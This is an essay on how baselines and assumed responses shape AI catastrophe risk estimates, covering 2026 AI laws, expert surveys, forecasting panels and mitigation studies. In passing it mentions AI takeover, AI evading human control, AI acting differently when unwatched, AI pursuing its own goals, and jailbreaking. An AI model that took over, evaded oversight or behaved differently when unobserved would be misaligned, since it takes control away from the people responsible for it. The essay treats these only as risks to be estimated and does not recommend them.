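The choice of baseline made a difference of trillions of dollars in 2025. Tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of that year, so taxes rose under the current-law baseline. CBO estimated that the Senate's bill, which extended the cuts and made many other changes, would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to that baseline. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline in which the cuts continued, and CBO estimated that the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion relative to that one.

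The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, uses "business as usual" to mean that current arrangements continue without the proposed change. The Treasury wants this case included in the analysis even when it would be completely unacceptable, because officials need a baseline for comparing the other options. A minister who is certain that Britain will take new action on AI should therefore still ask for the estimate that assumes no new action.

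None of these conventions fully settles how to treat a rule that exists but has not yet had its effect. Jerry DeMarco, Canada's environment commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that the baseline should include such rules. He was discussing a fund to cut methane emissions while new methane regulations were coming into force, and he said that only a baseline that includes those regulations can show what the fund adds (transcript on openparliament.ca).

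A California court allowed the opposite, according to Nossaman's *California Court Complicates Environmental Baseline Determinations*, a law firm's summary. It upheld an air-quality baseline that left out some cuts in lorry and bus emissions that a regulation required but nobody had yet achieved. Leaving out such cuts can make weakening a rule look harmless, because the air would be no dirtier than it is today. DeMarco's approach counts the required cuts, so it shows the harm of weakening the rule. An adviser assessing a proposal to delay or repeal an AI law should follow DeMarco and count the law as written.

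### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued for years about RCP8.5, a baseline that many people took for a forecast. It is the highest of four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, which researchers published in 2011 so that different groups could run their climate models on the same inputs. It is named after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. It was the only one of the four that assumed no policy to limit emissions, but about nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios published by then had lower emissions.

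The label "business as usual" came partly from the people who built the pathway, Riahi and colleagues, who used it in their 2011 paper on RCP8.5. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was more careful in 2014, saying that without additional efforts emissions would end up between RCP8.5 and RCP6.0, the next pathway down. But climate modellers often compared the highest pathway with the lowest because the contrast made the effects of warming easier to see, and readers could easily take this as a comparison between a world that does nothing and one that acts.

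Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected to this in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, a comment in *Nature*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would need a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which they considered very unlikely. The pathway leads to nearly 5°C of warming, while they expected about 3°C from the policies already in place. They wanted people to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome, partly because an exaggerated baseline can make the problem look hopeless, but they thought researchers should keep using it to study the worst case.

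Later in 2020, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They argued that total emissions since 2005 had matched the pathway to within 1%, and that it was the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended on emissions from land use, and that projections for fossil fuels were well below the pathway. Both sides could be right about the past, because the pathways don't differ much in their early years, and the disagreement about coal matters mostly after 2050.

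The dispute also affects how much credit climate policy deserves. Ord credits efforts to cut emissions with bringing them below the business-as-usual path. But if that path was RCP8.5, some of the gap would probably have appeared without any climate policy, because most no-policy scenarios were already lower. Similarly, an adviser on AI who uses Hall's 40% as "business as usual" would overstate what AI policy had achieved. Greenblatt's 75% for his least ambitious plan would also be a poor baseline for a new law, unless the world is already heading toward that plan.

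### Whether AI has a clean baseline

Some critics think the no-safety-effort case makes no sense for AI. It makes sense for an asteroid, which is coming whether or not anyone tries to deflect it. It also makes reasonable sense for climate change. A company gains almost nothing from cutting its own carbon dioxide unless somebody pays or forces it to, so researchers can imagine an economy that grows without anyone trying to cut emissions. But AI exists only because people build it, and they also want it to do what they ask. A forecaster who assumes no safety effort has to imagine companies making AI steadily more capable without making it any more controllable, although few customers would buy a system that ignored their instructions.

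It isn't clear whether a forecaster imagining a world without safety effort should remove the training method that made chatbots useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people rank a model's answers, then trained the model to give the kind of answer they preferred. Safety researchers had helped to develop this technique to make AI follow human wishes, but it also made a much better product. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Without the technique, the industry would have had much less to sell and probably much less money to build more capable systems, but a forecaster who keeps it is counting some of the most widely used safety work as ordinary business.

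This is a strong objection to the 40%, and to any claim about how dangerous AI would be "by itself", but a weaker one to estimates of AI risk in general. Customers notice when a chatbot ignores a request, but they are less likely to notice that it would behave differently if nobody were watching, or that it could help a skilled attacker build a weapon. Companies therefore have less commercial reason to look for those problems, and some of the work on them would stop if nobody cared about safety. The boundary between that work and what companies would do anyway is blurred, but some work clearly falls on each side.

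An official comparing policies doesn't need to find the boundary anyway. She can write a list of the laws and company practices that exist on a certain date, and ask for the risk with that list and the risk with the list plus the new policy. If L is the list, the risk the policy removes is

P(C | do(L)) − P(C | do(L and the policy))

The training technique is in L both times, so nobody has to decide whether it counts as safety work or product development. Advisers who disagree about that can still answer the same question. The date lets a reader check what was on the list.

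The list works less well when the new policy would change the things on it. Suppose a law requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, and most of them already run stricter tests voluntarily. Hall might think the law would cut the risk from 20% to 16% if the companies keep their own tests, but only to 19% if they drop them and do the legal minimum. The list doesn't show which is more likely, so the adviser has to forecast how companies will react to the law.

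It also gets less useful over long periods. "Companies test new models for the ability to help make biological weapons" is clear enough in 2026. By 2040 the same tests might be useless, because models could have abilities nobody had thought to test for. Hall has to say whether he assumes that companies keep the same tests, the same number of staff or the same share of their budgets. These assumptions can lead to very different risks if AI companies grow quickly. The choice hardly matters for a law that would take effect next year and show results soon after, but for a catastrophe by 2050 it could change the estimate more than the law does.

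Some of the list will be guesswork, because companies don't publish everything they do. An adviser inside a company may know that a safety team has lost half its staff, while an outsider still assumes it is fully staffed. Laws are much easier to check than company practices, which is a reason to list them separately.

### What has changed since 2023

A no-new-action estimate goes out of date even if the forecaster doesn't change her mind about AI. An estimate made in early 2023 that counted only laws already passed would have included almost nothing written specifically for the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and neither California nor New York had a law on such models. An estimate made in October 2026 has to include at least the following.

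| Measure | When it applies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. |
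| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six technology companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. It is voluntary. |

The European duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring them until a year later. A forecaster who assumes that companies always obey the law would have counted the duties in full from the start. One who expects companies to comply less when they cannot be fined would have added most of the effect in August 2026. Some of the effect is still to come, because companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

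The White House accord is the hardest to classify. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". No court can enforce it, so it adds nothing to the law-as-written case. In the frozen-practice case, it counts only to the extent that the companies had changed their practices by the chosen date, and they can't have changed much within days of signing. A forecaster who assumes only that the government does nothing new has to estimate how likely the companies are to keep their word. The same goes for the temporary pauses in training that some of them announced in 2026.

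The baseline can also lose safeguards. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. A forecaster who made a no-new-action estimate that November would have included the order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An adviser who counts the California and New York laws should say whether "no new action" also means nobody repeals them or has them struck down.

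If Hall said 20% in 2023 and says 20% again in 2026, his view of the danger has probably changed. His new figure includes the effect of the European and state laws. Unless he thinks those laws don't reduce the risk, he must now believe that AI would be more dangerous without them than he thought in 2023. An official who saw only the two figures would think his view had stayed the same.

An old estimate can also make a new policy look better than it is. Suppose Congress considers a national law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A comparison with a 2023 baseline would attribute all the benefits of these requirements to the law. But California already requires much of this from the largest American developers, so compared with a 2026 baseline, the law would reduce only the risk that remains under the state laws. If it also replaced those laws with weaker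 requirements, it could increase the risk, even though a comparison with 2023 would still show a reduction.

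## What published AI risk estimates assume about the response

People who publish estimates of AI risk rarely say what response from governments and companies they have assumed. Readers can sometimes infer it from the wording of a question or a later remark, but often there is no way to tell. Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2020, lists conditional and unconditional estimates on separate sheets, but he warned that it is often hard to be sure what conditions a forecaster has in mind. His sheet of mostly unconditional estimates includes a 5% chance, from a survey of AI experts, that machines able to do every task better than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect. But respondents were asked to assume that such machines would exist, so the 5% is capability-conditional.

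### Surveys of AI researchers

The group behind that survey has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The figure people now usually quote comes from a different question, which begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and then offers the alternative "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question gives no date and doesn't mention what governments or companies do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the 2023 results as a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

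The researchers collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The researchers had invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* The researchers think the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

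The natural reading of the question is that it asks for an all-things-considered estimate, because a respondent who expects strict regulation has no reason to leave it out. But some respondents may have imagined AI developing without intervention, and nobody knows how many did. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that some of the low answers surely allow for a ban or tight limits on AI. It would be a mistake to conclude from those answers that regulation is unnecessary.

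*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 "if science continues undisrupted". The latest edition of the survey gives 2042. A long ban on AI development might count as a disruption, so anyone who combines the date with the survey's risk estimate may be combining a forecast that assumes no ban with an estimate that allows for one.

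Answers also varied with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. When one version added a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4% instead of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the 14.4% as an "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

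In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put the general question to the audience of a talk at Harvard and added an assumption about the response: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares say the added sentence may have raised the answers, but they didn't ask anyone the question without it. The difference could also have other causes. The audience had chosen to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

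The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of advanced AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The definition doesn't say whether governments act in the meantime. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, while others called it low or said that too little was known to estimate it. The three professors might be predicting that regulation will fail or assuming that there won't be any.

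### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events such as elections. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, Hadshar reports medians of 12% and 2.13%, so the experts' median was four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction.

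The answers also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%, according to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

The forecasts are unconditional because the questions asked only whether the event would happen. Forecasters had to account for whatever response they expected, but the medians don't show what they expected. A superforecaster who gave 0.38% might think AI is easy to control, or might think it is dangerous and expect governments to stop it in time.

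### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

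| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional on AI capabilities, and neither scenario specifies a policy, so an official can't conclude from them that a policy of slowing AI down would remove 8 percentage points of risk by 2100. The experts had to imagine some response in each scenario, probably a different one. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, so part of the gap between the scenarios may reflect a response that comes too late. Some also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which would lower their risk estimates for rapid progress.

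Suppose an expert thinks that under rapid progress the risk is 16% with no new rules and 4% with strict ones, and that the two are equally likely. She answers 10%, the average. By her estimates, strict rules would lower the risk by 12 points in that scenario, more than the gap between the two scenarios. Another expert, like Costa, might answer 10% while thinking that rules make no difference.

Why progress is slow also matters. An expert may picture a world where AI turned out to be hard to build. That would be safer than a world where developers know how to build it and only a law is stopping them, because they might work in secret or race ahead once the law lapsed. The 2% is the risk if progress is observed to be slow, but a minister deciding whether to slow it would need to know the risk if she did.

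The scenarios also stop at 2030, while the estimates run to 2100, so the 2% includes 70 years in which AI could still overtake people. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argues that even the slowest scenario describes "nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. That is more capable than the institute's "capable assistant", but under either description, the 2% is not the risk in a world without advanced AI.

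To estimate a policy's effect from these figures, an official would need to know how the policy changes the chance of each scenario and the risk within it. Suppose rapid progress has a 40% chance and slow progress 60%, ignoring anything in between, and that the medians are one person's beliefs about what would happen under any policy. The total risk is then 5.2%. A law that cuts the chance of rapid progress to 30% lowers the total by 0.8 percentage points. A safety rule that doesn't change the pace of progress but cuts the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 7% lowers it more, by 1.2 points.

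The panel's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. These estimates don't cover how much such a response would help.

The other 50% can still include responses by governments or companies. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction because the models had already been released. Some forecasters expected a late restriction because they thought companies would respond by voluntarily holding back dangerous models.

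The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event did happen, the median expert gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Whether governments would respond to that warning by passing useful rules is a separate forecast, which could greatly affect an expert's estimate of catastrophe.

### What researchers and executives have said

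On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". In the post, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he doesn't say what response to the risk he assumes. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He may therefore not be counting on a solution, but he could still expect governments to step in.

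*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) adds the words "without proper safeguards" in its summary of the researcher's remarks. That would make the 10% figure a conditional estimate, but the phrase isn't in the post that CBS News quotes.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave a similar figure on BBC Newsnight that week. He said that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, and that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same article reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, warned Canada's House of Commons in March about models that could evade human control, but it does not quote him giving a probability. *The AI Risk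 Spectrum* lists his estimate as 20% without specifying which outcome he meant or what response he assumed.

It is unclear whether the risk estimates given by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI include the benefit of their own companies' safety work, or of laws they expect. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and once gave 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, but later said only that it was "big enough to take seriously". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. *Will AI kill us all—or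 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving's statement has no time limit.

Marcus Williams, who works on safety at OpenAI, did state his assumption. He put the chance of human extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and the leading companies don't agree to slow down. He also said that regulation and a slowdown were still quite possible, according to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*

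So his overall estimate must be lower than 70%, unless he thinks regulation or a slowdown wouldn't help, but he didn't say how much lower. Suppose the risk would be 10% with regulation or a slowdown. His unconditional estimate would be 34% if he gave such a response a 60% chance, and 16% if he gave it a 90% chance. In the second case, he might be only slightly more pessimistic than Hubinger about what will actually happen, although Hubinger's figure covers ten years instead of three.

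### Christiano's estimates and a reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out his views on doom in a 2023 post that separates several outcomes.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| – AI that people build takes over | 15% |
| – AI built by other AI takes over later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
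| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. His 46% combines the 22% for a takeover, the 9% for deaths without one, and 15% for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dictatorship. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the 46% among estimates of extinction risk, although Christiano put the chance that most humans die at less than half that. He said his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

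When a reader asked whether the figures allowed for efforts to prevent the danger, Christiano said they did, and called them all-things-considered estimates. Another commenter suggested separating the chance of disaster if governance is absent or mostly ineffective from the chance that governments and others respond correctly. The commenter put the first chance at 95% or more, because building very capable AI seemed somewhat easier than making it share human aims, but wouldn't give a firm number for the second.

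Christiano replied that with no effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the risk from AI that people build at about 50%, compared with his unconditional 15%. He thought the difference between his 50% and the commenter's 95% pointed to a real disagreement. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient, not that nobody tries.

That condition comes close to assuming the outcome. A doctor could say that patients whose treatment is too weak for their illness nearly always stay ill, but that is little evidence of how dangerous the illness is without treatment. The commenter's remaining 5% or less is the chance of escaping by luck. If an adequate response would remove all the risk, the 95% becomes an overall estimate of 76% when the chance of an adequate response is 20%, and 38% when it is 60%.

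Christiano's figures are closer to what an official needs, since 15% and 50% differ in how much effort people make. But the 35-point difference is too large to credit to any one law. His 50% assumes no safety effort, as Hall's 40% does, so the difference includes work that companies already do and might continue without being required to. Christiano said that it is hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation, and that "no effort" may not be a fully coherent case.

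Three years later he was more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no probability and did not say what response he was assuming, so nobody can tell how far his 15% estimate has risen.

### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known conditional claim about AI risk in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company builds superhuman AI with present methods, humans will go extinct. They believe that such a system will end up pursuing different aims from the ones its developers tried to train into it, and that engineers can't inspect it well enough to find out.

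This is a capability-conditional claim with an extra condition about method. It gives no probability that anyone will build such a system, so it isn't a forecast that everyone will die. An official who accepts it completely but sees a 30% chance that someone builds superintelligence this way by 2050 should put the risk from it at about 30%. A treaty that lowered that chance to 10% would reduce the risk by about 20 percentage points.

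The treaty would reduce the risk by preventing anyone from building superintelligence. The risk if someone did build it would stay near 100%, so anyone who judged the treaty by that figure would think it had achieved nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is therefore compatible with believing that policy could remove almost all the risk. The commenter's 95% would also be a poor guide to the treaty's effect, because the commenter's condition would no longer hold if the treaty worked.

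### The estimates side by side

In the table, "inferred" means that the assumption about the response is inferred from the form of the question, and "unknown" means that the published statement doesn't make the assumption clear. The table includes Ord's estimate for comparison.

| Estimate | Outcome | By when | Number | Response assumed | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Probably whatever respondents expect | Inferred |
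| 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Whatever forecasters expected | Inferred |
| Wave 9, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | Whatever experts expect in that scenario | Inferred |
| Wave 9, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% | Whatever experts expect in that scenario | Inferred |
| Kestin and Soares, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | Median in the 40–60% range | Companies largely unimpeded | Stated |
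| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | 10% | People take the risks seriously | Stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by AI that people build | No fixed date | 15% | Expected efforts to prevent it | Stated in a reply |
| Christiano, no effort | Same | No fixed date | About 50% | No effort to avoid a takeover | Stated in a reply |
| Commenter on Christiano | Extinction, takeover or disempowerment | No date | 95% or more | Governance absent or insufficient | Stated |
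| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | No date | Near certain, no percentage | None specified; superintelligence built with present methods | Capability condition stated |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Within three years | 70% | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Stated |
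| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | No date | About 50% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | Unknown | 10% or more | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25%, once 10% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Altman | Extinction | No date | About 2% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bengio, March 2026 | AI evades human control | "On the horizon" | None | Unknown | Unknown |

Six of these estimates are around 50% or higher, and all but Irving's come with a stated condition that makes disaster more likely. Ranking the forecasters by their estimates would therefore partly reflect their assumptions rather than how worried they are. For example, Christiano's 15% would put him close to Hubinger and his 50% level with Irving, although his beliefs about AI are the same in both cases.

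## Studies that ask for the risk with and without mitigation

Christiano first gave his 15% estimate without explaining the assumptions behind it. After readers questioned him, he explained them and added an estimate of 50% for a world with no effort. Some researchers have instead asked panels of experts for the risk both with and without new measures. Officials can use the difference between an expert's two answers only if they know which measures the expert had in mind. Some studies specify those measures much more clearly than others.

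### The MIT and Queensland study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to weapons. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the survey using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

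For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely she thought each level was over the next five years. She did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The business-as-usual figures are no-new-action estimates, and the pragmatic-mitigations figures are policy-conditional estimates, although that scenario doesn't name a policy.

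The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks. The reductions are approximate because most of the published figures with mitigations are rounded.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
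| AI that pursues its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with mitigations: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for AI's lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues don't treat 10% as an objective threshold, and they note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

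Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The financial threshold is less than a hundredth of Covid-19's estimated cost to the United States. They had planned to set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They concede that the thresholds may not match across types of harm, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

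The 21.5% and 12% for dangerous capabilities are close to Hall's 20% with no new action and 12% after a modest response, but Hall's figures are for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

The reductions for different risks can't be added together, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the sum would count some of the same benefit twice. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks into a total, because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If each had a 10% chance, treating them as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

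### What the fall in risk means

The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They worried that a specific figure, such as spending as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers to a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. But they acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

The experts' comments suggest that they imagined different kinds of mitigation. One expert on discrimination imagined bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulations, and assumed that companies would apply some of these unevenly. Another, on toxic content, imagined stronger filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. One expert thought that pragmatic measures would reduce the risk from AI that pursues its own goals only "by a relatively small amount". An expert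 who imagined weak rules that everyone obeys might give the same risk estimate as one who imagined strict rules that many companies evade.

The wording also partly determines the answer. A measure is cost-effective only if it does some good, so an expert asked to imagine cost-effective efforts has to imagine that they reduce the risk. Lind, who expects strict rules to push AI development towards careless developers, would have had no way to express that view. Saeri and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in severity for all 24 risks, which shows that the experts agreed on the direction, but the wording made any other answer hard to give.

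Two of the 24 risks partly describe how governments and companies behave. "Governance failure" means that regulation doesn't keep up with AI, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. If governments and companies make sensible efforts to address AI risk, both problems have probably already eased. This may be why the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion in the table.

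Saeri and colleagues warn against assuming that the risks whose estimates fell most are the easiest to reduce. Those risks had high estimates to begin with. The experts may have thought them more tractable or had in mind mitigations already under way, or the higher estimates may have had more room to fall. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and they didn't ask which mitigations would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce.

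Starting levels don't fully explain how far the estimates fell, because power centralisation started slightly higher than competitive dynamics but fell by 7 points instead of 10. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most stubborn risk, since the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. But 80 people rated power centralisation and a partly different group of 68 rated competitive dynamics, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

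It is also unclear whether experts counted California's law on advanced AI as an "existing practice". The law had passed by the last round but hadn't yet taken effect.

One expert, commenting on AI that performs worse for some groups than for others, asked whether harm in the survey meant absolute harm or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The expert gave the example of formulas for estimating kidney function. Some make certain patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants and more die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Whether the formula is responsible for those deaths depends on whether the patients would otherwise have had the test.

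MIT's website presents the results with less caution. Its page of interactive charts, *Severity & Concern*, ranks the risks by "how much mitigations reduce" their severity and doesn't mention that experts may have imagined different mitigations. Its summary for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that significantly more action is needed, because most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument uses the remaining risk instead of the reduction, but it still depends on which mitigations the experts imagined. If they imagined weak ones, a remaining risk of 12% doesn't show how much risk would remain under a strong law.

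The selection of experts could affect the results too. Some nominated themselves on a public form, and Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. If the panel overstated every risk by a factor of two, the mitigations would still reduce the risk from dangerous capabilities by 44%, but that reduction would be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

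The study also doesn't report how likely these efforts are, so its figures don't give an unconditional estimate. An expert who shared the average views on dangerous capabilities and thought mitigations were as likely as not would put the overall risk at about 17%.

### Two safeguards against a man-made epidemic

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of a narrower harm and more specific measures. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities. The study reports the median expert's estimates.

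| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (unconditional) | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for AI companies to protect their models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving help it would normally refuse. The other is a law that requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

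Going by these medians, the AI ability adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 89% of that increase. They remove 68% of the total risk of 1.25%, which includes some risk unrelated to AI.

The institute calls the 0.3% a "baseline", but it is an unconditional estimate, which doesn't assume that no new action is taken. It covers futures in which AI can help people make influenza and futures in which it can't, with or without safeguards. A risk that returns almost to 0.3% could therefore still be higher than the risk in a world without AI.

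The 0.85 points is the difference between two medians. Such a difference can be far from the reduction that a typical expert expects, as the invented forecasts below show.

| Forecaster | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| B | 1.25% | 0.2% | 1.05 |
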